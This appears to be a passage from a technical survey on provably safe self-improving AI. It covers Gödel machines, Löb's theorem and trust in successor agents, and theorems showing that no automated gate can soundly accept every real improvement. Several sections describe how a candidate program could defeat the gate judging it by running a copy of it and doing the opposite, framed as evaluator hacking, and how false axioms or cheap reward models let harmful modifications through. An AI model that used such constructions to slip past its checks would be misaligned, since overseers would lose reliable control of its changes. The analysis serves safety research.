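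Schmidhuber calls this search asymptotically optimal because the factor $1/P(w)$ does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, as long as the same technique solves it. The factor can still be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a technique that needs 1,000 steps, and a computer that runs a billion steps per second, the search takes roughly:

| Length of the proof technique | Search time |
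|---|---|
| 8 instructions | 100 seconds |
| 12 instructions | 12 days |
| 20 instructions | 3 million years |

The machine may reduce this factor by improving its own searcher, but it has to find the first proof with its original searcher. Designers can add useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine need not derive them. They can also install a different searcher, since the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any searcher. Automated provers have become far stronger since 2003, and one of them could serve as the searcher.

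The axioms may be too weak to prove that a modification is an improvement, and any sound gate that relies on proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. The search can then go on forever, using steps that the solver could have used. In the example, the unmodified machine earns 5,000, although it would earn nearly 10,000 if it gave all its steps to the solver. Giving up the search is itself a modification, so the machine must first prove that the searcher would not find anything good enough to make up for the lost time, which may be true but impossible to prove.

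Schmidhuber replies that the machine ignores changes it cannot prove to be improvements, and that humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. But people regularly adopt changes they have only tested, and many of these turn out well. His reply shows that the machine is as good as a human mathematician could be under the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

### What holds for a bounded machine

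The Gödel machine is a bounded agent in the computational sense. It runs on ordinary hardware with limited memory, and its utility function accounts for the time it spends thinking. AIXI, by contrast, needs unlimited computation. AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable version, first examines all proofs up to a length $L$, which takes time on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$, and it cannot change this procedure. AIXI(t,l) could serve as the initial solver in Schmidhuber's design. If the best action is to press a lever repeatedly, the machine may find a short proof that it should abandon AIXI(t,l)'s long preparation and start pressing.

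The Global Optimality Theorem therefore needs no adjustment for limited computing power. It covers only the modifications the machine makes, so it holds trivially for a machine too slow to make any. If the axioms are true, a slow machine finds fewer proofs than a fast one, but they are just as reliable. If the proofs are too long to find, the machine keeps running its initial solver on part of the computer's time. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is "always harmless", because a computer twice as fast makes up for a searcher that takes half the time.

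That is too optimistic if the axioms may be false. Suppose the plant robot has an axiom that watering is always followed by a moist reading. One day it waters the plant and gets a dry reading. It records the reading as an observed fact, so its axioms and observations now contradict each other. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for any program. The next candidate that the searcher writes could pass the test, even if it erases the solver.

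One false certainty can remove all of a Gödel machine's protection, whereas a small error in the probabilities causes only a limited loss for the perfect optimisers with wrong beliefs that Tětek and colleagues studied. Schmidhuber suggests using probabilistic axioms, since an unlikely event does not contradict a prediction that it is unlikely. He also recommends probabilistic axioms for the hardware, because real components sometimes fail. Theorems about such a machine, and therefore its guarantee, would hold only with some probability.

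Probabilistic axioms can still be wrong, and designers who want to be sure their axioms are true have to assume very little, for example by allowing $M$ to contain every computable environment. If a proof must hold for every environment in $M$, useful proofs are then very hard to find, because for almost any change $M$ includes an environment in which that change reduces reward. Assigning a probability to each environment helps, but the proofs are then about expected reward under those probabilities, which may differ from the true ones. Stronger axioms allow more modifications but leave more room for a false axiom. The theorem assumes that the axioms are true, so it can't be used to decide how strong they should be.

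The axioms can also change, because their text is part of the memory that *switchprog* may overwrite. Schmidhuber expects the machine to add derived theorems to them to save time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that only the machine's own evaluation protects the axioms. Any rule that must survive every modification would have to be enforced from outside the program.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no full implementation before their own attempt. They found the original specification hard to program because it describes the future in clock time and does not specify how the switchbit relates to *switchprog* or how the memory represents the environment and the rewards. They replaced clock time with *continuations*, a standard programming device that represents the instructions still to come. The revised target theorem compares two continuations, "wait until time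 $t$, then run *switchprog*" and "carry on as usual". The machine can look for a proof by deriving theorems from the axioms, or it can write a candidate first and then evaluate both continuations on a copy of itself until it settles the comparison or runs out of time.

Two years later the project was still unfinished. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink described Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself. The code has about 50 million opportunities per second to do this, and Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on describing the system's behaviour formally inside the system, and he saw Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing provers would work, because they are usually built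 to reason about something that doesn't change, and here they would have to reason about a running program that contains the prover.

Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start such an "ultimate algorithm" and wait for results. He expected that people would have to test and correct a growing system, much as they do with children. The theorem covers only changes that the machine makes itself, so it does not account for such corrections.

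Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct published criticism in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, proving that a change to an AI system will help is impossible in practice. Their example is an agent that uses a language model to write software. Giving it a tool for running tests seems obviously helpful, but the effect depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool designed for one setting may confuse the agent in another.

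Their own system instead tests each modified agent on programming problems. In 80 rounds of modification, it raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A Gödel machine could not have made any of these changes without axioms about how the language model behaves. But the tests guarantee nothing about later modifications, and the system may get stuck with an agent that no single change improves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore have the system keep an archive of earlier agents and modify those as well as the latest one.

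Other designs also do without the proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by a measure of all its descendants. This measure approximates the part of the target theorem that covers later modifications. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with statistical evidence and accept a weaker guarantee.

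The criticism applies less to changes whose effects follow from the code alone. If a faster routine always gives the same output as the one it replaces, the proof needs no axiom about how a language model will react to the change, so a proof is at least conceivable. The machine would still have to prove that installing the routine now is better than continuing to search.

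## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A Gödel machine may replace itself with a successor that also acts only on proofs. It must first establish that the successor's proofs will lead to good actions, without knowing in advance what those proofs will be. If both programs reason from the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the machine from doing this in the obvious way, which is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

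The safety theorem for perfect optimisers avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent already knows the value of every policy it could choose. An agent that must deduce those values from axioms lacks this knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper. According to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, which starts a repeating pattern. Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder version, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder. An agent that simply keeps learning for many years may face this version too, because it may become much smarter than its past self.

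### The theorem

Let $T$ be a consistent theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of logic that never leads to a contradiction, and suppose that it includes ordinary arithmetic. Because one can code proofs as numbers, arithmetic can express the statement "$T$ proves φ", written □φ. The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

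$T$ can prove □φ → φ only for those φ that it also proves, even though the implication just states that $T$'s proofs of φ are reliable. The assurance adds nothing in those cases.

The proof uses the self-referential sentence $L$, "if $T$ proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, $T$ proves that $L$ is equivalent to □L → φ. Suppose $T$ proves □φ → φ.

1. If $T$ proved $L$, it could also prove □L, and from the two together it could prove φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside $T$, so $T$ proves □L → □φ.
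2. Combining this with □φ → φ, $T$ proves □L → φ.
3. That is exactly what $L$ states, so $T$ proves $L$.
4. $T$ can verify its own proof of $L$, so it proves □L.
5. From steps 2 and 4, $T$ proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ states that $T$ is consistent. A consistent $T$ therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A robot that considers a successor

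Suppose the plant robot can water the plant or pour bleach on it, and that it acts only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe for the plant. The axioms of $T$ are true, and the robot can prove from them that watering is safe and that bleach is not. The robot is considering whether to hand control to a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule.

The successor will pour bleach only if $T$ proves that bleach is safe. But $T$ proves that bleach is unsafe, so the successor will pour it only if $T$ is inconsistent. Since $T$ is consistent, the successor will never pour bleach. The robot cannot prove this, because $T$ does not prove its own consistency. The robot therefore has to reject a harmless successor that follows the same rule as itself, and it would have to reject an exact copy for the same reason.

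The robot could run the successor's program and see that it finds a proof for watering first, but then the robot would be doing the successor's work, and a useful successor will meet situations the robot has not worked through. A human engineer who is confident that $T$ is consistent could approve the successor at once. The obstacle comes from requiring the robot to prove everything it relies on, and is not evidence that the successor is dangerous.

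### Successors with weaker axioms

The robot can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. PA(1) adds axioms stating that everything PA proves is true, PA(2) adds the same for PA(1), and so on. A robot that uses PA(7) can approve a successor that uses PA(6).

*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* illustrates the drawback with a gambling game. In each round, the program in control can either take its winnings or double down and let another program control the next round. AI(7), which uses PA(7), will double down on AI(6), but not on a copy of itself. Even if the host always offers the next program down, the doubling stops at AI(0) because no program in the series uses a weaker theory.

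Starting from a stronger theory only delays the point at which the layers run out. A robot whose theory has infinitely many layers can approve successors with any finite number of layers, but each successor has a particular number, and every later successor must have fewer. With each lost layer, the successor can also prove less. For example, Goodstein sequences may grow enormously but always return to 0. PA can prove this for each starting number separately, but not for all of them in one statement. PA(1) can, so a robot that uses PA(1) would lose this knowledge if it handed over to a successor that uses PA.

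### Constructions that avoid the descent

The robot's rule can be relaxed so that the robot can rely on its successor's proofs without having to conclude that they are true, but the relaxed rule permits every action. Call an action *acceptable* if it is safe, or if $T$ proves that it is acceptable. $T$ can then prove, directly from the definition, that if an action is provably acceptable then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves that *every* action is acceptable, including pouring bleach.

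Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that technically work. One is an endless sequence of theories, $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, all at least as strong as an agreed minimum, in which each theory has axioms that allow it to rely on proofs in the next. In the simplest version, $T_0$ can shift its own proofs up one level and so prove itself reliable, which makes it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a condition that $T_n$ may rely on $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. $T_0$ can check this condition for any particular $n$ but cannot prove it for all $n$, and this blocks the shift. However, $T_0$ also proves that some $n$ breaks the condition, which means that ZF is inconsistent, so an agent would have to accept a statement that hardly any mathematician believes in order to approve its successor.

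Their other construction uses a single theory with an extra constant, $k$, of unspecified value. If $k$ is above 0 and a successor proves that an action is safe for $k$ steps, the parent may conclude that the action is safe for $k-1$ steps. The theory is consistent because $k$ can stand for any whole number. The parent and successor reason equally well, but it is unclear why an agent should be satisfied with a guarantee for an unknown number of steps.

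Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, finds both constructions clever but nonstandard, and suspects that any solution will be like this unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

### Successors that may think but not act

Weaver begins with a case that requires less trust. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports a proof that watering is safe. The machine cannot act on the report, because it can conclude only that a proof exists, not that watering is safe. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning if it establishes that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write out.

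A simple rule solves both cases. If a statement permits an action, then "$T$ proves this statement" permits it too. But the rule is not general enough. Suppose an action requires the statement $A(n)$ to be true for every number $n$, and the machine has proved that, for every $n$, $T$ proves $A(n)$. The rule does not apply, because the machine has not proved that $T$ proves the general statement. The rule also fails if the machine knows only that a statement is either true or provable.

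Weaver therefore adds a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means "has a perfect rational justification". The axioms let the machine infer "$A$ is assertible" from $A$, but not the reverse. The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine also treats "$A$ is assertible" as permission for whatever $A$ permits, it can act in all the cases above.

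Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. It isn't enough for the original axioms to be consistent. Weaver's counterexample is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, but its enlarged version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The logical consequences of assertible statements are also assertible, so every statement is then assertible and the machine has permission to do anything. A Gödel machine also needs true axioms, for much the same reason.

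Applied to a self-modifying machine, Weaver's approach lets the machine rewrite the parts that reason but not the part that acts. The new reasoning can use a theory as strong as the old one. The drawback is that some of the code can never change, and Omohundro's argument about hidden copies and interpreted layers gives reason to doubt that such a restriction would hold.

Weaver offers a third nonstandard construction for cases where the successor must also be able to act. It uses an infinite sequence of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one more than the next. Agent 1 may take an action once it has proved that the action makes it assertible, κ₁ layers deep, that the goal will be achieved (two layers would mean "it is assertible that it is assertible"). Agent 2 needs only κ₂ layers. Agent 1 can prove that whatever agent 2 does will meet agent 2's standard, and the existence of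 agent 2's proof adds one more layer, for a total of κ₁. Agent 1 may therefore activate agent 2 if it can also prove that agent 2 will act.

Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the κs have no definite values. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about the κs, and sufficiently large ordinary numbers would satisfy those axioms. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

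### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns certainty, so an agent might avoid the obstacle by accepting high probability instead. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the idea as a market. Each statement's price on day $n$ is its probability, and a slow deductive process reveals more theorems over time. The defining condition is that no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit.

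Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm comes to trust its own future prices. If it conditions today on a statement's price being above 0.9 on some chosen later day, its probability for the statement is at least about 0.9, with an error that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the trust is never exact.

The algorithm is computable, though far too slow for practical use. The greater weakness for self-modification is that the guarantee holds only in the limit. A trader makes only a limited profit from a finite number of mistakes, so the condition permits any finite number of bad prices. An agent that approves its successor on day 1,000 therefore has no guarantee that the prices it relies on that day are good.

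Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but this does not establish that they will approve good successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Logics that avoid the theorem

Another possibility is to change the logic of the agent's beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions under which Löb's theorem holds with "believes" in place of "proves":

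- The agent can consider statements that refer to its own beliefs, as $L$ refers to its own provability.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by simple inference.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

Many standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the last three conditions, and people can plainly think about self-referential statements. But applying Löb's theorem to these logics gives absurd results. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. With Löb's theorem, this implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has an axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent, which with Löb's theorem implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

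Ahrenbach proposes two logics with relaxed axioms that avoid these results. Designers could also drop the axiom that knowledge is true, but Ahrenbach leaves this for future work because it would need a substantial philosophical defence.

Relaxing the fourth condition would block the proof of Löb's theorem, but an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of $T$ cannot simply relax it, because arithmetic proves that if $T$ proves φ, then $T$ proves that it proves φ. The condition is less certain to hold when proofs have a maximum length, because a proof that another proof exists may be longer than the original.

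### Provers with a length limit

A real machine can only search for proofs up to some length, say $k$ symbols, so one might hope that Löb's theorem fails for it. The best-studied test of this hope is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots with unlimited search cooperate with each other. To see why, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate itself. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ.

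Löb's theorem, which prevents a robot from approving its successor, also allows the two FairBots to cooperate. In both cases, proving that a statement is true if it is provable is enough to prove the statement itself.

*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* explains why a limit on proof length might change this. A FairBot that considers only proofs of length up to 10¹⁰⁰ can establish that a *short* proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate. Löb's theorem requires establishing that a proof of any length would do so.

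Critch (2016) found a way round this by treating all limits together, and published the result as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, and let φ[k] be a statement that may mention $k$. In the form given by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, the theorem is as follows. If, for some number $k_1$,

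$$T \vdash \forall k > k_1\; \left(\Box_k\,\varphi[k] \to \varphi[k]\right),$$

then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that, for every $k$ above it, $T$ proves φ[k] in at most $k$ symbols.

Critch's proof assumes that the theory can express every computable function, can write the number $k$ in roughly log $k$ symbols, and allows abbreviations in its proofs. It also assumes that the theory can verify any of its proofs with a second proof at most a fixed multiple as long as the first.

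FairBot meets the theorem's condition because the statement about short proofs holds for every $k$. Two FairBots with limit $k therefore cooperate once $k$ is large enough. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that others had expected this result, but that the lack of a satisfactory written proof was a reason for suspicion.

The theorem implies that the fault in the relaxed rule, which made every action acceptable, can stay hidden until the robot can check longer proofs. Suppose a robot calls an action acceptable if it is safe, or if $T$ proves in at most $k$ symbols that it is acceptable. When $k$ is very small, no proof that short shows that pouring bleach is acceptable, so the robot refuses to pour it. Once $k$ passes the threshold, such a proof exists and pouring bleach becomes acceptable. Designers who tested the robot on a slow computer could therefore miss the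 fault and then trigger it by installing a faster one.

### The price of a limit

Duclaux and colleagues avoided all four of Critch's assumptions by working in one specific theory, PA with an added axiom about the two actions in the game. This theory can express every computable function and write numbers briefly, and their argument uses no abbreviations. They also proved that the theory can verify a proof of length $n$ with a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in $n$, whereas Critch had assumed a fixed multiple of $n$. The weaker bound is enough because the argument verifies only proofs whose length is some power of log $k$, and the 16th power of such a length is far below $k$ when $k$ is large. They checked the whole argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code, which is about 159,000 lines long.

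The threshold $k_2$ is unknown, since the proof establishes only that it exists. It could be very large if the degree is high. As a rough calculation, suppose the proof to be verified has log₂ $k$ symbols and verifying it takes (log₂ $k$)¹⁶ symbols. The verification would then fit into $k$ symbols only once $k$ passed about 3.5 × 10³², and no computer could write out a proof that long. The true threshold could be much lower, since 16 is only an upper bound on the degree, or higher, since the calculation ignores all constants.

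Some guarantees hold whatever the limit on proof length. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, and the theory's theorems are true. Duclaux and colleagues find throughout that results hold at every limit if they depend only on the theorems being true, but only for sufficiently large $k$ if they depend on a proof being short enough.

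The robot's original problem changes in a different way if the successor searches only for proofs of up to $k$ symbols, with $k$ fixed. To exclude bleach, the parent must prove that no proof within that limit concludes that bleach is safe. There are finitely many candidates, so $T$ has a proof that checks each one. The parent's argument therefore always exists, but it may be too long for the parent to use.

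Ruling out bleach amounts to proving that $T$ has no contradiction shorter than about $k$ symbols. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that such a proof needs at least $k^c$ symbols, for some $c > 0$. They say it is an open question whether about $k$ symbols are enough.

They also show that a parent with the same limit as its successor cannot always predict what the successor will do after a failed search. Their example is a program that searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding the proof would make the proved statement false, so the search must fail in a theory whose theorems are true. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most $k$ symbols can show that it does.

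If approving a successor always takes more symbols than the successor's own limit, the limits must shrink from one generation to the next, much as the theories did in the gambling game. How many generations the chain can last depends on how fast they shrink. Suppose the first agent can use proofs of a billion symbols. If approval takes 100 symbols more than the successor's limit, the chain can last for ten million generations. If it takes twice the successor's limit, the chain ends after about 30 generations. But an agent that modifies itself to become more capable would presumably want the limit to rise.

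The obstacle found with unlimited proofs also affects limited provers, but it makes trust in a successor harder to prove rather than impossible. No single proof can justify trust in successors with every limit. A proof does exist for any one fixed limit, but nobody has calculated how long it would be for a realistic system. Until someone does, designers cannot use the theory to predict whether the obstacle would stop a particular machine or barely slow it down.

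Levine lists as an open problem the closely related question of how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with $k$ symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, even for one standard theory, would let a designer set a proof-length limit high enough to use Löb's theorem. Levine suggests starting with a weak theory and two simple programs, running the proof search, and recording the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate.

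## Deciding automatically whether a modification is an improvement

Many current self-modifying systems use an automated gate to decide whether to accept each modification. The gate may be a test suite, a reward model (a trained model that scores outputs) or a second language model acting as a reviewer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that, for unrestricted programs, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other modification. A gate can do this if "improvement" means a better result within a fixed time limit, but a series of accepted modifications may then make the agent steadily worse at tasks that take longer.

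### Programs, scores and gates

The model treats an agent as a program $p$ and a modification as the replacement of $p$ by a candidate program $q$. Programs may run forever. The *true score* $J(p)$ measures how good a program really is, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate $V(p,q)$ is a procedure that always halts and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). It is

- *sound* if it accepts $q$ only when $J(q) > J(p)$
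- *complete* if it accepts $q$ whenever $J(q) > J(p)$.

The main theorems use a very simple score, $J(p)$, which is 1 if the program $p$ halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. For the plant robot, input 0 could stand for a dry reading and output 1 for watering. A program then scores 1 if it eventually waters after a dry reading, and 0 if it does something else or computes forever.

### A program that is good if rejected

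Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete for this score. Suppose someone had built such a gate, and let $p$ be a program that always waits, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now write a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$ and acts against the verdict:

$$\varphi_q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (wait)} & \text{if } V(p,q) = 1, \\ 1 \text{ (water)} & \text{if } V(p,q) = 0. \end{cases}$$

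Here $\varphi_q(0)$ is the output of $q$ on input 0. The gate always halts, so it either accepts or rejects $q$. If it accepts $q$, then $q$ waits and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ waters and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

To run the gate on itself, $q$ needs access to its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. Inserting the text of any program $e$ into a fixed template gives a program that runs $V(p,e)$ and outputs the opposite of the verdict. This insertion is a mechanical operation on text, and the theorem guarantees that, for any such operation, some program behaves exactly like the result of applying the operation to its own text. The program $q$ is the one the theorem gives for this insertion.

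The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, provided that some program scores higher than another. Expected reward over a fixed number of steps is one example. It does not directly cover scores that reward speed, because two programs with the same outputs may run at different speeds.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* presents $q$ as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which an agent exploits the procedure that judges it. But only half of the construction resembles real cheating. A proposer that learns what the gate accepts might well produce programs that are bad if accepted, but it has no obvious reason to make those programs good if rejected.

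### What Rice's theorem already implied

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed $p$, "scores higher than $p$" is a property of this kind. *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that Theorem 1 is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It lists three additions: for any given gate, a concrete program that defeats it; an extension to searching for improvements; and conditions that restore the guarantees. The first addition is modest, because a standard proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem in the same way. The paper also includes versions of the proofs of its three main theorems for the proof checker Lean.

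The connection with Rice's theorem also shows that the impossibility does not depend on self-reference. Take any program $a$, and let the candidate be "run $a$, then water". This candidate improves on $p$ exactly when $a$ halts. A sound and complete gate could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. None of these candidates refers to the gate. Designers can stop a proposer from targeting the gate's mistakes by keeping it from learning anything about the gate, but this cannot make the gate sound and complete.

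### Searching for one improvement

A designer may not need a correct verdict on every proposed modification, since one improvement is enough to make progress. Suppose a generator produces an endless list of proposals for replacing $p$. A searcher reads the generator's code and either returns one of the proposals or reports that it found none. The searcher is *sound* if it returns only improvements, and *weakly complete* if it always returns a proposal when the list contains an improvement.

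Theorem 2 states that, even for this seemingly easier task, no searcher that always halts can be both sound and weakly complete for every generator. The proof uses a generator that proposes a new program $q$ first and $p$ every time after that. When $q$ runs, it applies the searcher to this generator. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ waits and is not an improvement. If the searcher returns anything else, $q$ waters and is an improvement, but the searcher has either reported no improvement or returned $p$, which does not improve on itself.

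The requirement that the searcher always halts is essential. If designers already know that $p$ scores 0, a searcher could run all the proposals side by side, a few steps at a time, and return the first one that waters. It would find an improvement whenever one existed, but would otherwise search forever. With this searcher, the program $q$ in the proof would run a search that runs $q$, and neither would ever finish.

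### Random, hidden and human gates

Proposition 1 concerns gates that flip coins and accept each real improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. No such gate can halt whatever the coins show. If one did, there would be only finitely many coin sequences to consider for each modification, so an ordinary program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

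Removing the randomness can take a lot of computation. If the gate flips 20 coins, the program has to try about a million sequences. Random gates may therefore offer some protection against candidates with little computing time, a case Proposition 1 does not cover.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such candidates still exist. This protection may weaken over time, because the proposer can learn to predict the gate from its verdicts and comments. A gate that changes with experience also fails on some candidate at any given moment, because Theorem 1 applies to the gate with its current memory treated as fixed.

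Making the gate more intelligent does not help either, because Theorem 1 covers every program that always halts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) similarly argues that an AI supervisor capable of checking a general AI system must also be general, so checking the supervisor raises the same problem, however many layers of supervision designers add.

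The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always halts. This does not show that people would do better, because if a program could predict all of a reviewer's verdicts, it would be a gate with the same verdicts, and Theorem 1 would apply to it.

### Gates that guarantee only soundness

A gate can easily achieve soundness alone by rejecting every modification, or completeness alone by accepting every one. A more useful sound gate is a proof-checking gate, which accepts a modification only if the proposal includes a proof that $J(q) > J(p)$. It always halts because checking a given proof takes finitely many steps, and it is sound if the proof system proves only true statements.

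Such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every pair of programs for which the gate would accept some proof by going through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the real improvements. Let $q$ be a program that waters at once. It improves on every program that never waters, so a list of all improvements would provide a list of all programs that never water. A computer can already list the programs that do water by running all programs side by side. It could then decide whether any given program waters by waiting for it to appear on one of the two lists. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the gate must miss some improvements. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to its list by hand would make the list complete.

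With this simple score, the difficulty is proving that the current program $p$ scores 0. If the replacement $q$ waters, a record of its run proves it. But if $p$ computes forever, there may be no proof that it will never water, and the gate then rejects even an obviously good replacement. If there is such a proof, the gate can accept every improvement on $p$. Under a more demanding score, such as whether a program waters after every dry reading it could ever receive, it may also be impossible to prove that $q$ is good.

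Schmidhuber accepts that the Gödel machine would pay this cost even with unlimited computation.

### Limits on running time

Designers can recover both guarantees by changing what the gate has to judge. Let the *bounded score* $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ halts on input 0 within $T$ steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the searcher consider only the first $B$ proposals, and allow the generator $T_E$ steps to produce each one. The searcher then works as follows:

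1. Run the current program for at most $T$ steps and record its bounded score.
2. Run the generator for at most $T_E$ steps to obtain the next proposal. If it takes longer, skip that proposal.
3. Run the proposal for at most $T$ steps. Return it if its bounded score is higher than the current program's.
4. Stop after $B$ proposals and report that there is no improvement.

By Theorem 3, this searcher always halts and returns only proposals with a higher bounded score. If the generator produces all $B$ proposals in time and at least one has a higher bounded score, the searcher returns one. With $T$ = 1,000,000, $B$ = 100 and $T_E$ = 10,000, it simulates at most 102 million steps. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

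The self-referential program no longer defeats the searcher. Suppose the first proposal, $q$, runs this searcher and then does the opposite. The searcher must simulate $q$, which takes at least one step for every step of $q$. If $q$ finished within the limit, its run would contain a simulation of that entire run plus further work, which is impossible. So $q$ runs out of time and has a bounded score of 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it.

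If $q$ ran past the time limit, it would eventually detect that the searcher had rejected it, and would water. Its true score is therefore 1, and the searcher has missed a real improvement. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which guarantees completeness only for the bounded score.

Most agents interact with an environment, so limiting the number of steps is not enough to make the score computable. Proposition 3 also requires finitely many actions and percepts, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and computable rational numbers for all probabilities and rewards. A gate can then calculate the expected reward exactly by enumerating every possible history. If the rewards are arbitrary computable real numbers, the gate can only approximate the scores. It remains sound if it accepts a modification only when the approximations show a clear gap, but it then misses smaller improvements.

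An exhaustive calculation may also take far too long. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 44 can add at most about 0.1 to the plant robot's value, but a gate that calculated 44 steps ahead would still have to evaluate about 18 trillion sequences of readings. A practical gate would test a sample of them, which would make its scores noisy.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes building AI systems from components with proven properties and requiring that the systems always halt. If every candidate is certain to halt, a gate can determine the simple score by running the candidate and reading its output, and it doesn't need a fixed time limit.

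Requiring programs to halt does not ensure that a gate can decide whether a modification is an improvement when the score covers infinitely many inputs. Consider a program that, on input $n$, runs another program $a$ for $n$ steps, then waits if $a$ has finished and waters otherwise. This program always halts, but it waters on every input only if $a$ never halts, and no gate can decide in general whether $a$ halts. Gumbau Mezquita similarly objects that requiring systems to be finite and to halt makes each one checkable individually but doesn't guarantee anything about every system that self-modification might produce. Building systems only from proven components can still work, because it restricts which candidates reach the gate.

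### Gates that are cheaper than the programs they judge

The searcher in Theorem 3 is safe from self-reference because running it takes more time than a candidate has. A faster gate lacks this protection. Suppose candidates have 1,000,000 steps and a reward model reaches its verdict in 10,000. A candidate that contains a copy of the reward model can run it on itself and do the opposite, with almost all its steps left. The candidate's bounded score is then 1 if the model rejects it and 0 if the model accepts it. The reward model therefore cannot be both sound and complete, even for the bounded score.

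Any gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score must therefore sometimes take nearly $T$ steps or more. There is no general shortcut for finding out what a program does in a million steps. Complexity theorists have used the same kind of argument since 1965 to prove that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

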